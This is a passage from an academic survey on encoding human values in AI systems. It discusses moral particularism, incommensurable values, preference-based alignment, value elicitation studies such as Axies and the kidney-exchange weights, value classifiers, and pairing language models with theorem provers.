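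Yudkowsky's argument therefore succeeds against a fixed list of values that a powerful system uses to search a wide range of options, but it is much weaker against a system that chooses between a few options that people have drafted and refers unfamiliar options back to those people.

### Reasons that change direction

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. He starts from the claim that a fact that favours an act in one case may be neutral, or count against it, in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. If principles fix whether each fact counts for or against an act, no finite set of them will be right in every case.

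In medicine, the same consideration can count for or against treatment depending on the case. A patient's refusal is usually a reason against treatment, but a diabetic patient whose blood sugar falls dangerously low can become hostile and refuse food, and her refusal is then a sign that she needs sugar. A taxonomy with fixed weights cannot represent this reversal, because respecting a refusal always adds to an option's score.

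In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) make a more practical version of the objection. They built Delphi, a language model that predicts people's moral judgments, and they argue that AI systems apply abstract rules badly when principles compete. Their example is lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people.

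John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) contains the best reply to Dancy. A default is a rule whose conclusion stands unless something defeats it. One default can defeat another by outranking it, or can exclude it from consideration altogether. Four defaults cover several versions of the refusal case:

- d1: if the patient refuses, withhold the treatment.
- d2: if the treatment would save the patient's life, give it.
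- d3: if the patient was not competent when refusing, exclude d1.
- d4: if the patient refused this treatment in writing while competent, withhold it.

Suppose that d1 and d4 both rank above d2.

| Patient who refuses a life-saving treatment | What happens to the defaults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | d1 outranks d2 | Withhold |
| Feverish and not competent | d3 excludes d1, leaving d2 | Treat |
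| Feverish, with an earlier written refusal | d3 excludes d1, but d4 outranks d2 | Withhold |

The same refusal counts in the first row but not in the second, even though d1 is the same in both. Reversing the refusal's effect takes another default, which recommends sugar when a diabetic patient refuses food *and* shows signs of low blood sugar. Horty treats such a combination as the reason, while Dancy would say that the refusal is the reason and the other facts only enable it to be one. An engineer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the program makes the same recommendation on either account.

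Horty's reply shows that general rules can accommodate reasons that favor an action in one case and count against it in another, but not that a finite number of rules is enough. For example, the written refusal in d4 should not count if a relative forced the patient to sign it, but a system with no default for coercion would withhold treatment without flagging any uncertainty. Defaults make this easier to fix, since an engineer can add the exception without rewriting d4.

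### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers argue that certain values have no common measure. Suppose a singer with a throat tumour can have surgery, which would give her about ten more years but destroy her voice, or radiotherapy, which would give her about five and spare it. Joseph Raz discusses choices of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and the argument runs as follows:

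1. Neither treatment is better than the other.
2. Surgery with an extra week of life is better than surgery without it.
3. Surgery with the extra week is still not better than radiotherapy.
4. If the original treatments were equally good, the extra week would make surgery better than radiotherapy.
5. So the treatments are not equally good, and no numerical score can represent the comparison.

The last step follows from arithmetic. If surgery and radiotherapy have the same score, anything that scores higher than surgery also scores higher than radiotherapy.

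A sceptic can reply that one treatment is better but the singer doesn't know which. The argument cannot rule this out, but it would be odd to insist that a week must settle the matter for someone who knows all the medical facts. John Broome suggests that "better than" is vague in these cases, so it is indeterminate which treatment is better. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", for comparable options when neither is better and they aren't equal.

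A partial order can rank surgery with the extra week above surgery without it and leave radiotherapy unranked against both. The system still has to choose, and it could pick any option that no available option beats, but a series of such choices can leave it with a worse option than it started with. It may switch from surgery with the extra week to radiotherapy, which isn't worse, and then to surgery without the extra week, which isn't worse than radiotherapy. To prevent this, the system has to remember which options it has given up and refuse any option worse than one of them.

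Asking the patient is usually better than picking at random. Raz holds that reasons can fail to settle a choice, leaving it to the person's will, and Chang thinks that people can create reasons for themselves by committing to an option. A program that picked at random would deprive the singer of that choice. If nobody is available to ask and delay is dangerous, the designer needs a fallback rule, such as choosing the option that keeps the most alternatives open, and should state that the rule is itself a value judgment.

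A missing comparison in the order can also mean that nobody has asked about it yet. A system should record which missing comparisons reflect considered judgments, because asking more questions would fill in only the others.

These difficulties also affect learned values, because a standard reward function gives each output a single number and so cannot represent the singer's position either. When assessors split evenly between two replies, they may think the replies equal, be unable to compare them, or disagree strongly. The argument therefore counts against numerical scores, whether an engineer wrote them or a model learned them. The ability to represent partial orders is one of the clearer advantages of explicit form.

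### Preferences as a stand-in for values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors include incommensurability in a wider critique of using preferences to represent values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, summarise the approach under attack as three assumptions:

- Preferences adequately represent human values.
- Being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible.
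- Aligning AI with data about preferences is a sound way to make it safe.

The first assumption is the most relevant here. Words such as "cruel" and "dignified" both describe and evaluate an act, but a record that someone chose option A over option B leaves out the description.

Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment and report that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Their sampling made this result likely, because they started with four influential papers on training models on human preferences or feedback and collected work that cites them. The review is good evidence about that line of research, but it doesn't show how often researchers who build taxonomies or argumentation frameworks do the same.

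Defenders of preference data can accept much of the critique. It succeeds against treating preferences as values, but a person's choice can still be evidence of what they value. Choosing also lets people express a view without adopting a researcher's theory, and developers can ask assessors for their reasons.

It doesn't automatically support explicit form either. Sierra, Osman and colleagues define a value as a preference between states of the world, so their formal model shares the first assumption, and using a weighted taxonomy to pick the highest score comes close to the second. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A hospital assistant, for example, would follow standards for hospital assistants, and people could write those standards in logic or plain English.

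### Shared words and shared concepts

Choices can also mislead an observer who doesn't know how the person understands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person recognises the lane might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

In a longer example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she knows about the route, and infers that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues propose inferring her rewards and her understanding together:

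P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the path that Alice took, R is her reward function, and T̃ is how she thinks the world works. Suppose an observer initially gives a 50 per cent chance that she prefers the bakery and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that she knows about the building. After one trip to the restaurant, the chance that she prefers the bakery falls to one in three, whereas the standard method would put it at zero. If she later chose the bakery from a street with open routes to both places, the observer could infer that she prefers the bakery and that she hadn't known about the building on the first trip.

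Their simulations used three small mazes with shortcuts that some simulated people did not recognise. In the hardest scenario, the person could reach the preferred goal in only one maze. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. One hundred human participants watched the same routes, and their judgments were closer to the joint method's. The joint method's task was easy, however, because the researchers included the correct concept among a few possibilities, whereas real observers often don't know which concept they are missing.

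Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the resulting loss of performance:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms, γ is the weight on the future, and D is the largest difference between the real world and the person's picture of it. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and a door that the person wrongly thinks is locked (D = 2), the limit is 180. Total rewards then lie between −10 and 10, so the gap cannot exceed 20. The formula allows for a large error, but the evidence that errors occur comes from the simulations.

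People can share an explicit value and still mean different things by its terms. Suppose a hospital and a patient's family both accept the rule that competent patients may refuse treatment. The hospital counts a feeding tube as treatment, and the family counts it as food. They agree on the formula and the ranking of values but disagree about whether the patient may refuse the tube. Writing down what "treatment" covers would expose the disagreement, which is a good reason to ground values in checkable properties. Concepts need not be settled before values, though. The joint method infers both together, and people often discover that they meant different things when they disagree about a decision.

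### Contesting, revising and seeing values

Many supporters of explicit values argue that people can contest only what somebody has stated. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) supply the premises for this argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*: societies form and change their ethics through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery, and debate requires transparency about the norms being debated. When a model has learned from judgments, people can see its verdicts but not the norms behind them.

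"Only" is too strong, because people can object to a verdict without knowing what produced it, as users of Delphi's public demonstration did. But an objection to a stated rule covers every case under it, while an objection to one verdict may leave similar verdicts in place. Stating the rule is also not enough, because the patient needs to understand it and get an answer from someone with the power to change it. A hospital that published its rules in formal logic and allowed no appeal would offer less room for dispute than one with an opaque model and a doctor who listens. Talat and colleagues object to automating moral judgment at any level of accuracy, partly because nobody can hold a machine to account, and that objection applies to readable rules as well.

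The next claim is that people can revise a stated value without retraining. This is true when rules make the decision while the system runs, but not when developers have trained the rules into a network. Delphi shows how much work revision can take without explicit rules. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the team selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, paid people to correct the answers, and trained an improved model. The rate of disagreement with statements that a particular group has a particular human right fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. A rule that every group has every listed right would reduce that rate to zero but wouldn't address prejudiced remarks that don't mention rights.

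A developer can also change a language model's plain-English instructions without retraining the model, though the effects are harder to predict than those of editing a symbol. Symbolic edits can have unexpected effects too, as changing the weight of wellbeing did in the refusal taxonomy.

Finally, explicit form can make conflicts visible. Suppose 60 per cent of assessors prefer one reply and 40 per cent prefer another. The usual formula gives the first a reward about 0.4 higher, and a system that always picks the higher reward never picks the reply the minority prefers. An explicit model can keep both positions. Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that breaks a situation into parts and draws a graph of the judgments that contradict one another. For "mass genocide for greater good", the graph sets a positive judgment of achieving a greater good against negative judgments of killing.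 A program then searches for the most consistent set of judgments and reaches a negative verdict. The hybrid's accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult cases and fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones.

Many of the judgments in the graph come from Delphi, so a reader can see that two of them conflict without learning why Delphi made either. A visible conflict can also result from poor encoding, as in the refusal taxonomy that left out competence.

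### Who chooses the values

Someone still has to choose the values in a readable list. Sheth and Roy want societal values to come from experts, meaning trained officials who act for the population with the support of legislation. They distinguish these values from the preference patterns of a large group, which may contain biases shared by the whole population. They consider such patterns unsuitable for an AI system unless regulators audit them further.

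Jiang and colleagues argued for the opposite approach, learning from many people's judgments. They reasoned that society has not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who implement a set of them impose their own values, which scientists alone should not do. Learning from many people would avoid this problem. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a theorist could look for common patterns in people's judgments of particular cases.

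The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since neither gives the choice of values to AI researchers. Sheth and Roy give it to public institutions, which can claim an authority that a laboratory lacks. Their proposal depends on institutions that people can remove or overrule, and it offers little guidance on matters the law does not cover, such as most white lies. Delphi's developers are right that a population's judgments cover such everyday matters. Their claim that learning from those judgments avoids choosing values is weaker.

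Researchers made value-laden choices at several points in Delphi's development:

- **Whose judgments:** the annotators were mainly educated white Americans.
- **Which situations:** Talat and colleagues found that a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly supplied much or all of three source datasets.
- **Which biases to correct:** the developers included examples meant to reduce racism and sexism, and acknowledged that goals of equity can guide the selection of data.
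- **What counts as an error:** in the human rights test, they treated every disagreement as evidence of bias.

Several of these choices seem reasonable, but they still affect what a model learns. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires designed for people and found mostly liberal Western views. Delphi's answers ranked autonomy above community and divinity, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The answers vary with the wording of the questions, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but the general leaning is consistent with the views of the people who supplied the judgments.

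Talat and colleagues add that a model that outputs moral judgments is prescriptive, even if its developers intended only to describe opinion. While averaging guesses about an ox's weight works because there is a true weight to estimate, averaging moral judgments tends to favour the status quo, including prejudices such as hostility to Roma people where most of the population shares it. They call the result "populism without democracy" because it relies on the views of a majority that never took part in a debate or a vote.

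By 2025, Jiang and colleagues claimed only that learning from examples minimises the role of researchers' values, and accepted that complete neutrality may be impossible. This claim is fair for individual verdicts, because the team did not decide most of the 1.7 million judgments in the training data. It is less convincing for the system as a whole. For example, the hybrid uses ten moral principles that the team took from the philosopher Bernard Gert, and according to the 2021 argument, scientists should not make that kind of selection alone.

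Learning from examples therefore moves much of the choice into the selection of people, cases and corrections, where it is harder to see. A hospital that trained a model on its doctors' judgments about confused patients might get a different policy than if it had asked former patients. By choosing whom to ask, the hospital would be choosing between those policies, and patients could dispute that choice only if the hospital told them about it.

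## Studies of how values are drawn from people and texts

Whoever builds a value taxonomy or an argumentation framework has to get its contents from somewhere. A hospital could ask people what matters to them, infer it from their choices, or look for it in what they write. Whichever it does, it can make three kinds of error:

- It can miss a value, as the taxonomy that left out honesty did.
- It can misname a value. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion because her religion forbids it, a record that she values autonomy is at best half right.
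- It can rank values wrongly, for example by putting wellbeing first for patients who would put autonomy first.

A method can avoid one of these errors and still make the others. Most studies test for only one or two of them, so a good score is evidence only about the errors tested.

### Values for a particular context

Schwartz's ready-made list of ten value types includes hedonism and stimulation, which are not much help to a council choosing between wind turbines and solar panels. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a list made for one decision works better. In their method, Axies, a small group of annotators read what citizens wrote about a policy and name the values behind it. The comments came from two Dutch consultations in spring 2020, with 59,461 usable comments on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 on energy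 policy in Súdwest-Fryslân.

Axies has four steps:

1. Each annotator reads comments alone. A program turns every comment into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then shows the comment furthest from those the group has already seen and from the values the annotator has already listed.
2. The annotator adds a value, edits an existing one or moves on, and stops when new comments no longer change the list. A comment that loneliness kills more people than the virus might lead to "mental health".
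3. The group merges its lists, starting with the two most similar values. For each pair, the annotators decide whether to combine them, reword them or leave them alone.
4. The group writes a defining goal for each value.

Six researchers and graduate students worked in two groups of three, and each group made one list of values for each of the two topics. The four lists had between 9 and 14 values and took about nine person-hours each, which is little time for a town or a hospital. The study did not compare Axies with a version without the program, so it is unknown how much the automatic selection of comments contributes.

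Having two groups gives some evidence about missing values, because a value that one group overlooked might appear on the other's list. Crowd workers labelled the same 100 comments per topic with each list, and Liscio and colleagues measured the overlap between values v₁ and v₂ as

J(v₁, v₂) = |O₁ ∩ O₂| / |O₁ ∪ O₂|

where O₁ and O₂ are the sets of comments labelled with each value. Every value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other. "Economic prosperity" matched "economic security", for instance, and "planning for rainy days" matched "technical reliability". However, the test counted any overlap above zero. If workers applied one value to 20 comments and another to 15, a single shared comment would be enough, with a J of 0.03. All six annotators were also highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35, so both groups could have missed the same thing.

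Two further participants rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker. They rated the Covid values highest for Covid policy and the energy values highest for energy policy, and in both cases the values on Schwartz's list scored much lower. This is unsurprising, since a value like "energy independence" is more clearly relevant to energy policy than "hedonism" is. The paper calls the raters policy experts, but they were graduate students with a background in policy. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 at first and 0.74 after they discussed their differences.

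The results from 72 crowd workers are more informative. The workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values, probably because psychologists have spent decades refining the definitions. The least clear value in any Axies list was "distrust". Its defining goal was that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf, which sounds more like independence, so the name may be wrong. Yet when the workers labelled comments, they used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other more.

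Liscio and colleagues measured that agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ corrects for chance agreement, so if annotators agree on 80 per cent of comments and would agree on 70 per cent by guessing, κ is only 0.33. Average agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, and only two of the ten reached what researchers usually call fair agreement. Many Axies values reached fair agreement and a few reached substantial agreement, but overall agreement was low for every list. A context-specific list therefore reduces misnaming, but much of it remains.

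General and context-specific value lists can also be used together. In the energy comments, Schwartz's self-direction and universalism each overlapped with several Axies values. Most of the overlaps were weak, but they suggest a taxonomy with general values as the upper nodes and context-specific ones below them. None of these tests concerns ranking. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) point out in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* that Axies does not support reasoning about which values people put first.

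### From choices to weights

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. An algorithm searches for the largest set of workable trades. When several sets are equally large, most exchanges decide who gets a kidney using weights set by a committee. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, derived the weights from the public's judgments instead.

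The researchers first asked 100 online workers to propose four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to.

| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health unrelated to kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

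Only the top three attributes went on to the next stage. Letting participants supply the attributes keeps researchers from imposing their own, but the counts show what came to mind, not necessarily what people would endorse. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that many more participants might have agreed to consider criminal record if asked directly, and that the instructions used age as an example. A follow-up survey that listed every proposed attribute would catch some of the considerations that people care about but didn't mention.

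A second group of 289 workers then chose between fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The researchers fitted the 8,092 choices to the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to fit reward functions. Written with scores p = eʳ in place of rewards r, it is

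P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The researchers fitted it twice, once with a separate score for each profile and once with scores built from the three attributes.

| Patient | Chosen | Separate score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
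| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column differs from the published one, which appears to have several scores in the wrong rows. If the attributes act independently, a patient with two drawbacks should have a score equal to the product of the scores for each drawback alone. The published order breaks this rule and also ranks a healthy heavy drinker above a light drinker with cancer, contrary to the participants' choices. The order in the table above satisfies the rule (0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038, for example) and matches the choices. The simulations used the separate scores, so the apparent misprint does not affect them.

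After the rows are corrected, the two sets of scores are close. Each drawback counted about the same whatever else was true of the patient, so fixed weights describe these judgments well. But the choices involved only three simple facts, and none could cancel another the way a patient's incompetence cancels a refusal.

The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, and it would be a serious mistake to read them as measuring how much more people think that patient matters. Even if everyone preferred younger patients only slightly, the gap in scores would be enormous. An algorithm that maximised the total score would save one healthy 30-year-old light drinker over seven other people, one of each remaining type, because those seven scores add up to 0.48. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds Q, the largest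 number of patients who can receive a kidney, and then maximises the total score among solutions that give kidneys to at least Q patients.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but with them the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all the change fell on pairs with a hard-to-match combination of blood types, such as those with a type O patient, and for these patients the tie-break could decide whether they got a kidney.

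In another simulation, the researchers kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993. The matches hardly changed. So when weights are used to break ties, errors in their order matter much more than errors in their size. This makes the weights easier to elicit, but the result would not carry over to a system that trades one patient against several.

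Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights on real patients. The study measures how people rank patients' attributes, but gives little evidence of the values behind the ranking. Someone who passes over a heavy drinker may think the transplant is less likely to succeed, or may think the drinker brought the illness on himself. An engineer who labelled the weight for drinking "responsibility" would be guessing, and the guess would matter for any patient whose heavy drinking had no effect on the prognosis.

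### Whether people apply their own ranking

A system that has the right values in the right order still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. In value-based argumentation, the rule is that an attack fails only if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* compared this rule with the judgments of Argentine students in four experiments, using value rankings the students reported themselves.

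The third experiment gives the clearest result. Fifty-six students read two arguments about a defendant:

- A: convict him, because the evidence shows that he committed the crime.
- B: a court cannot use that evidence, because someone obtained it illegally.

Argument B attacks argument A by removing its support, and A does not attack B. Someone who ranks evidence above legality should ignore the attack and accept both arguments, while everyone else should accept only B. No ranking justifies accepting A alone, but 45 per cent of the students did so. Another 27 per cent accepted only B, and 14 per cent accepted both.

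Many students seem to have picked the argument whose value they preferred and rejected the other. A model that used only values and ignored attacks predicted about 60 per cent of their judgments, against 49 per cent for the framework. The paper also reports a wider gap, with 22 per cent for the framework and 85 per cent for the hypothesis that people never accept an argument together with its attacker. This second comparison favours the hypothesis, because it counted as correct if a student accepted A, B or neither, while the framework had to predict the exact answer.

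The first two experiments were less decisive. In both, a diabetic woman who has lost her insulin considers taking some from an acquaintance's empty house. The framework and the values-only model did about equally well in the first experiment (70 and 72 per cent), and the framework did better in the second (69 and 63 per cent). People therefore tend to prefer agreeable values in some disputes, but not as a general rule.

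These experiments also show how hard it is to name the value behind an argument. One argument was that the woman may take the insulin if she replaces it later. Bench-Capon had linked this argument to property, but only one of the 64 students in the first experiment chose property alone. More than a third chose life alone, and almost a third chose both. For the argument that she need not replace it if she is too poor, the share choosing life alone rose from 11 per cent in the first experiment to 69 per cent in the second, after the researchers changed how students entered their answers. An engineer who had run only one of these surveys could not have known how much the form affected the result.

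The rankings also changed. In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two versions of a trial with the same structure, one with the words for "convict" and "acquit" reversed. Fifteen of them changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality, and the changes tended to favour the lenient conclusion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some people adjust their ranking to suit the verdict they want.

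These findings don't refute value-based argumentation as a standard for good reasoning, since people can reason badly, but they do affect how engineers should obtain rankings of values. Bench-Capon and colleagues' algorithm infers a ranking from the arguments a person accepts. It would find no ranking for a student who accepts only A, even though the student may have a clear one. Asking people directly is safer, ideally about several cases with different outcomes.

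In the treatment refusal case, the argument that the feverish patient was not competent succeeds under every ranking of autonomy and wellbeing. A relative who cares most about autonomy may still reject it, so a system that can show its argument is sound may not persuade the family.

### Classifying values in text

Identifying values in comments by hand is slow, so researchers train classifiers to do it. Human annotators first label a collection of texts with the values each text expresses. A model trained on these labels estimates a probability for each value and reports the values that pass a cut-off. Researchers then compare its predictions with human labels on texts that were not used in training.

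The best-known collection is ValueEval, which Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 9,324 arguments from sources that include religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. Three crowd workers labelled each argument with values from a list of 54, grouped into 20 categories. One argument can have several labels.

Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because most values are absent from most arguments. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 arguments appeal to humility, and a classifier reports humility in 50, of which 20 are correct. It is right about 950 of the 1,000 arguments, but a classifier that never reported humility would be right about 960. Researchers therefore use two other measures:

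- Precision is the share of reported labels that are correct, here 20/50 = 0.40.
- Recall is the share of true labels that the classifier reports, here 20/40 = 0.50.

The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.44. Averaging F1 across the categories makes rare values count as much as common ones. The best system in the 2023 ValueEval competition scored 0.56. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have missed 44 per cent of the correct labels, and 44 per cent of the labels it reported would have been wrong.

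Low recall means that a system missed values. A misnamed value counts as two errors, a false report of one value and a miss of another. F1 does not measure ranking, because the labels record which values an argument appeals to, not which matters most to the writer. A 2024 successor to the competition added the task of judging whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. This matters for a tool that reads policies, such as CAVA Press, since "patients may refuse" and "staff may override a refusal" both concern autonomy, but only the second constrains it.

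In *Explainable Moral Values* (2024), Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues combined a classifier with the ValueNet ontology to try to explain why the classifier chose a label, which even a high F1 score does not show. They used ten of ValueNet's moral foundations and violations, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. The ontology describes each one by its roles, such as "perpetrator" or "authority".

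The system works as follows:

1. A language model, Mistral-7B, writes a sentence and labels its parts with roles. In a sentence about a man who goes to prison on certain charges, "the man" is the suspect.
2. A reasoner called sandra compares those roles with ValueNet's descriptions and calculates the probability that the sentence fits each one.
3. An ordinary classifier uses the ten probabilities, alone or together with features of the text, to choose one label.

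Mistral-7B also produced the test data. The researchers showed it three examples of a value at a time and asked for a similar sentence, without mentioning values. Of 10,000 sentences, 6,844 passed checks for invented roles and bad formatting. The researchers trained eight types of classifier on two-thirds of these and tested them on the rest. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

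| Input to the classifier | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ontology probabilities only | 0.50 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.49 |
| Weighted word counts and ontology | 0.62 |
| Sentence vectors from a neural network | 0.45 |
| Sentence vectors and ontology | 0.57 |

Adding the ontology helped most types of classifier, sometimes by a lot. But the comparison favours the ontology, because its probabilities depend on role labels that Mistral-7B wrote along with each sentence, and the text-only classifiers didn't receive those labels. Some or all of the gain may come from the labels themselves. The paper doesn't test a classifier that receives the role labels without ValueNet, which would show whether this is the case.

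The labels used to measure misnaming are also uncertain. Each sentence is labelled with the value in the examples that prompted it, and no person checked whether the sentence expresses that value. When Lazzari and colleagues used the reasoner alone, the prompted value was the best fit for only 30 per cent of the sentences. They attribute this to descriptions that share many roles, though some of the sentences may express something else. Because every sentence has exactly one label, the experiment cannot measure how many values a classifier misses in a text that expresses several, and it does not measure ranking.

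The explanations were more useful for finding faults than for justifying answers. One of the readable models gives each word and ontology description a weight for each value. The name "John" had a large weight for several values because Mistral-7B used it so often. Only authority had its own ontology description among its ten most important features. For care, the descriptions of subversion and harm mattered more than the description of care itself. A developer can tell from these weights, but not from an accuracy score alone, that names should be removed from the data and ValueNet's definitions revised.

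The most accurate classifier still combined too many decision trees for a person to follow. A single tree, which a person can read from top to bottom, scored lower, at 0.42, with the same inputs. The researchers' public demonstration also has no category for text without moral content, so it gives even a weather report a moral interpretation.

### Disagreement between annotators

All these scores depend on human labels, and people often label the same text differently. Designers who treat this disagreement as noise need the opposite design from those who treat it as a real difference in values.

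If disagreement among annotators is noise, there is a right answer that some of them missed. The remedy is clearer definitions, more annotators and a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is correct 78 per cent of the time. With nine annotators, the figure is about 90 per cent. Axies takes this approach, assigning a value to a comment only if two of three workers chose it.

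If annotators disagree because their values differ, a majority vote discards the minority's values, and adding annotators only makes this more certain. The designer should record who gave which answer, keep a separate value system for each person or group, and combine these systems by a method that others can inspect. A classifier should predict the spread of answers and should not be penalized for failing to match a single label.

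Pooled results cannot distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. If 60 per cent of choices favour one patient over another, 60 per cent of people may firmly prefer that patient, or everyone may be unsure and lean slightly that way. The Bradley–Terry score is the same in both cases. Repeating the questions, for example a week later, would help, because changes in a person's answers indicate noise, while stable differences between people point to different values. The kidney study's existing data could provide a partial check. Each participant judged all 28 pairs, so researchers could count how often someone chose A over B and B over C, but C over A.

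The task also helps indicate whether disagreement is error. An annotator who labels a stranger's comment is judging what the writer cared about. The writer knows this better than the annotator, so disagreement is more likely to be error, and the best check is to ask the writer. In the Axies study, annotators agreed more when using specific labels than when using Schwartz's general ones on the same comments, which suggests that vague labels caused some of the disagreement. Participants choosing between patients, by contrast, are reporting their own priorities, so two people can give opposite answers without either being mistaken. Even one person's priorities can vary, because culture and the decision at hand both influence them, as Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) note in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*.

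The architecture that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed in 2025 builds this distinction into its structure. For a person j in context c, it scores an option e as

score = Σ wⱼ,ᵥ(c) × gᵥ(e)

where gᵥ(e) is how well the option serves value v and wⱼ,ᵥ(c) is how much that value matters to the person in that context. Everyone shares the same g, which the system learns from experts' comparisons, while each person has their own w. If experts disagree about how ecological a route is, training smooths the disagreement away. If travellers disagree about how much ecology matters, the system preserves it. The proposal has no experiments yet, and learning such weights from sequences of actions raises problems of its own.

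Its dividing line would also be wrong for some communities. The single parents and the older people who used uHelp disagreed about what fairness meant, and so about the grounding g. A system that assumed one shared grounding would treat this disagreement as noise and average the two definitions into one that neither community holds. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list groundings that vary between people as future work.

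## Experiments that pair language models with logical provers

Once a group has settled what a value means, someone has to translate the value and the facts of each case into formulas. Language models can now do much of this translation, called autoformalization, and a theorem prover can check the reasoning that follows. Most experiments that pair the two measure how often the prover finds a proof. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences.

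### From English to a proof

Farjami and colleagues tested a pipeline that repeats translation, proof and revision until the theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, can derive a hypothesis such as "you ought to give this treatment", or until it reaches a set number of revisions. The language model writes the formulas and sketches a proof for the prover to follow. Before the prover starts, a program checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a proof from them would be worthless.

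Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, describe an earlier version of this loop, called Explanation-Refiner. In one of their examples, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. In simplified form, the premise becomes:

Woman(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

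Here e is an event of playing, x is the person who plays, and y is the thing she plays. The hypothesis has the same form, with Instrument(y) in place of Violin(y). The prover has no information about violins, so the proof stops unless the explanation supplies the missing link:

∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))

Nobody would object to that premise. In ethics, the missing link is often the very thing that people disagree about.

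### Logics of obligation

First-order logic, the standard logic of predicates and quantifiers, has no built-in notion of duty. An engineer can define predicates called Obliged and Permitted, but the prover treats them as two unrelated words. It cannot get from "the surgeon is obliged to ask for consent" to "the surgeon is permitted to ask for consent" unless somebody adds an axiom:

∀a (Obliged(a) → Permitted(a))

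In the modal logic KD, a simple deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. O p means that p is obligatory, and P p, short for ¬O¬p, means that p is permitted. KD gives each possible world at least one acceptable alternative. O p is true at a world if p holds in all of its acceptable alternatives, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. Since there is always at least one, a surgeon who asks for consent in all of them asks in at least one, so O p → P p always holds.

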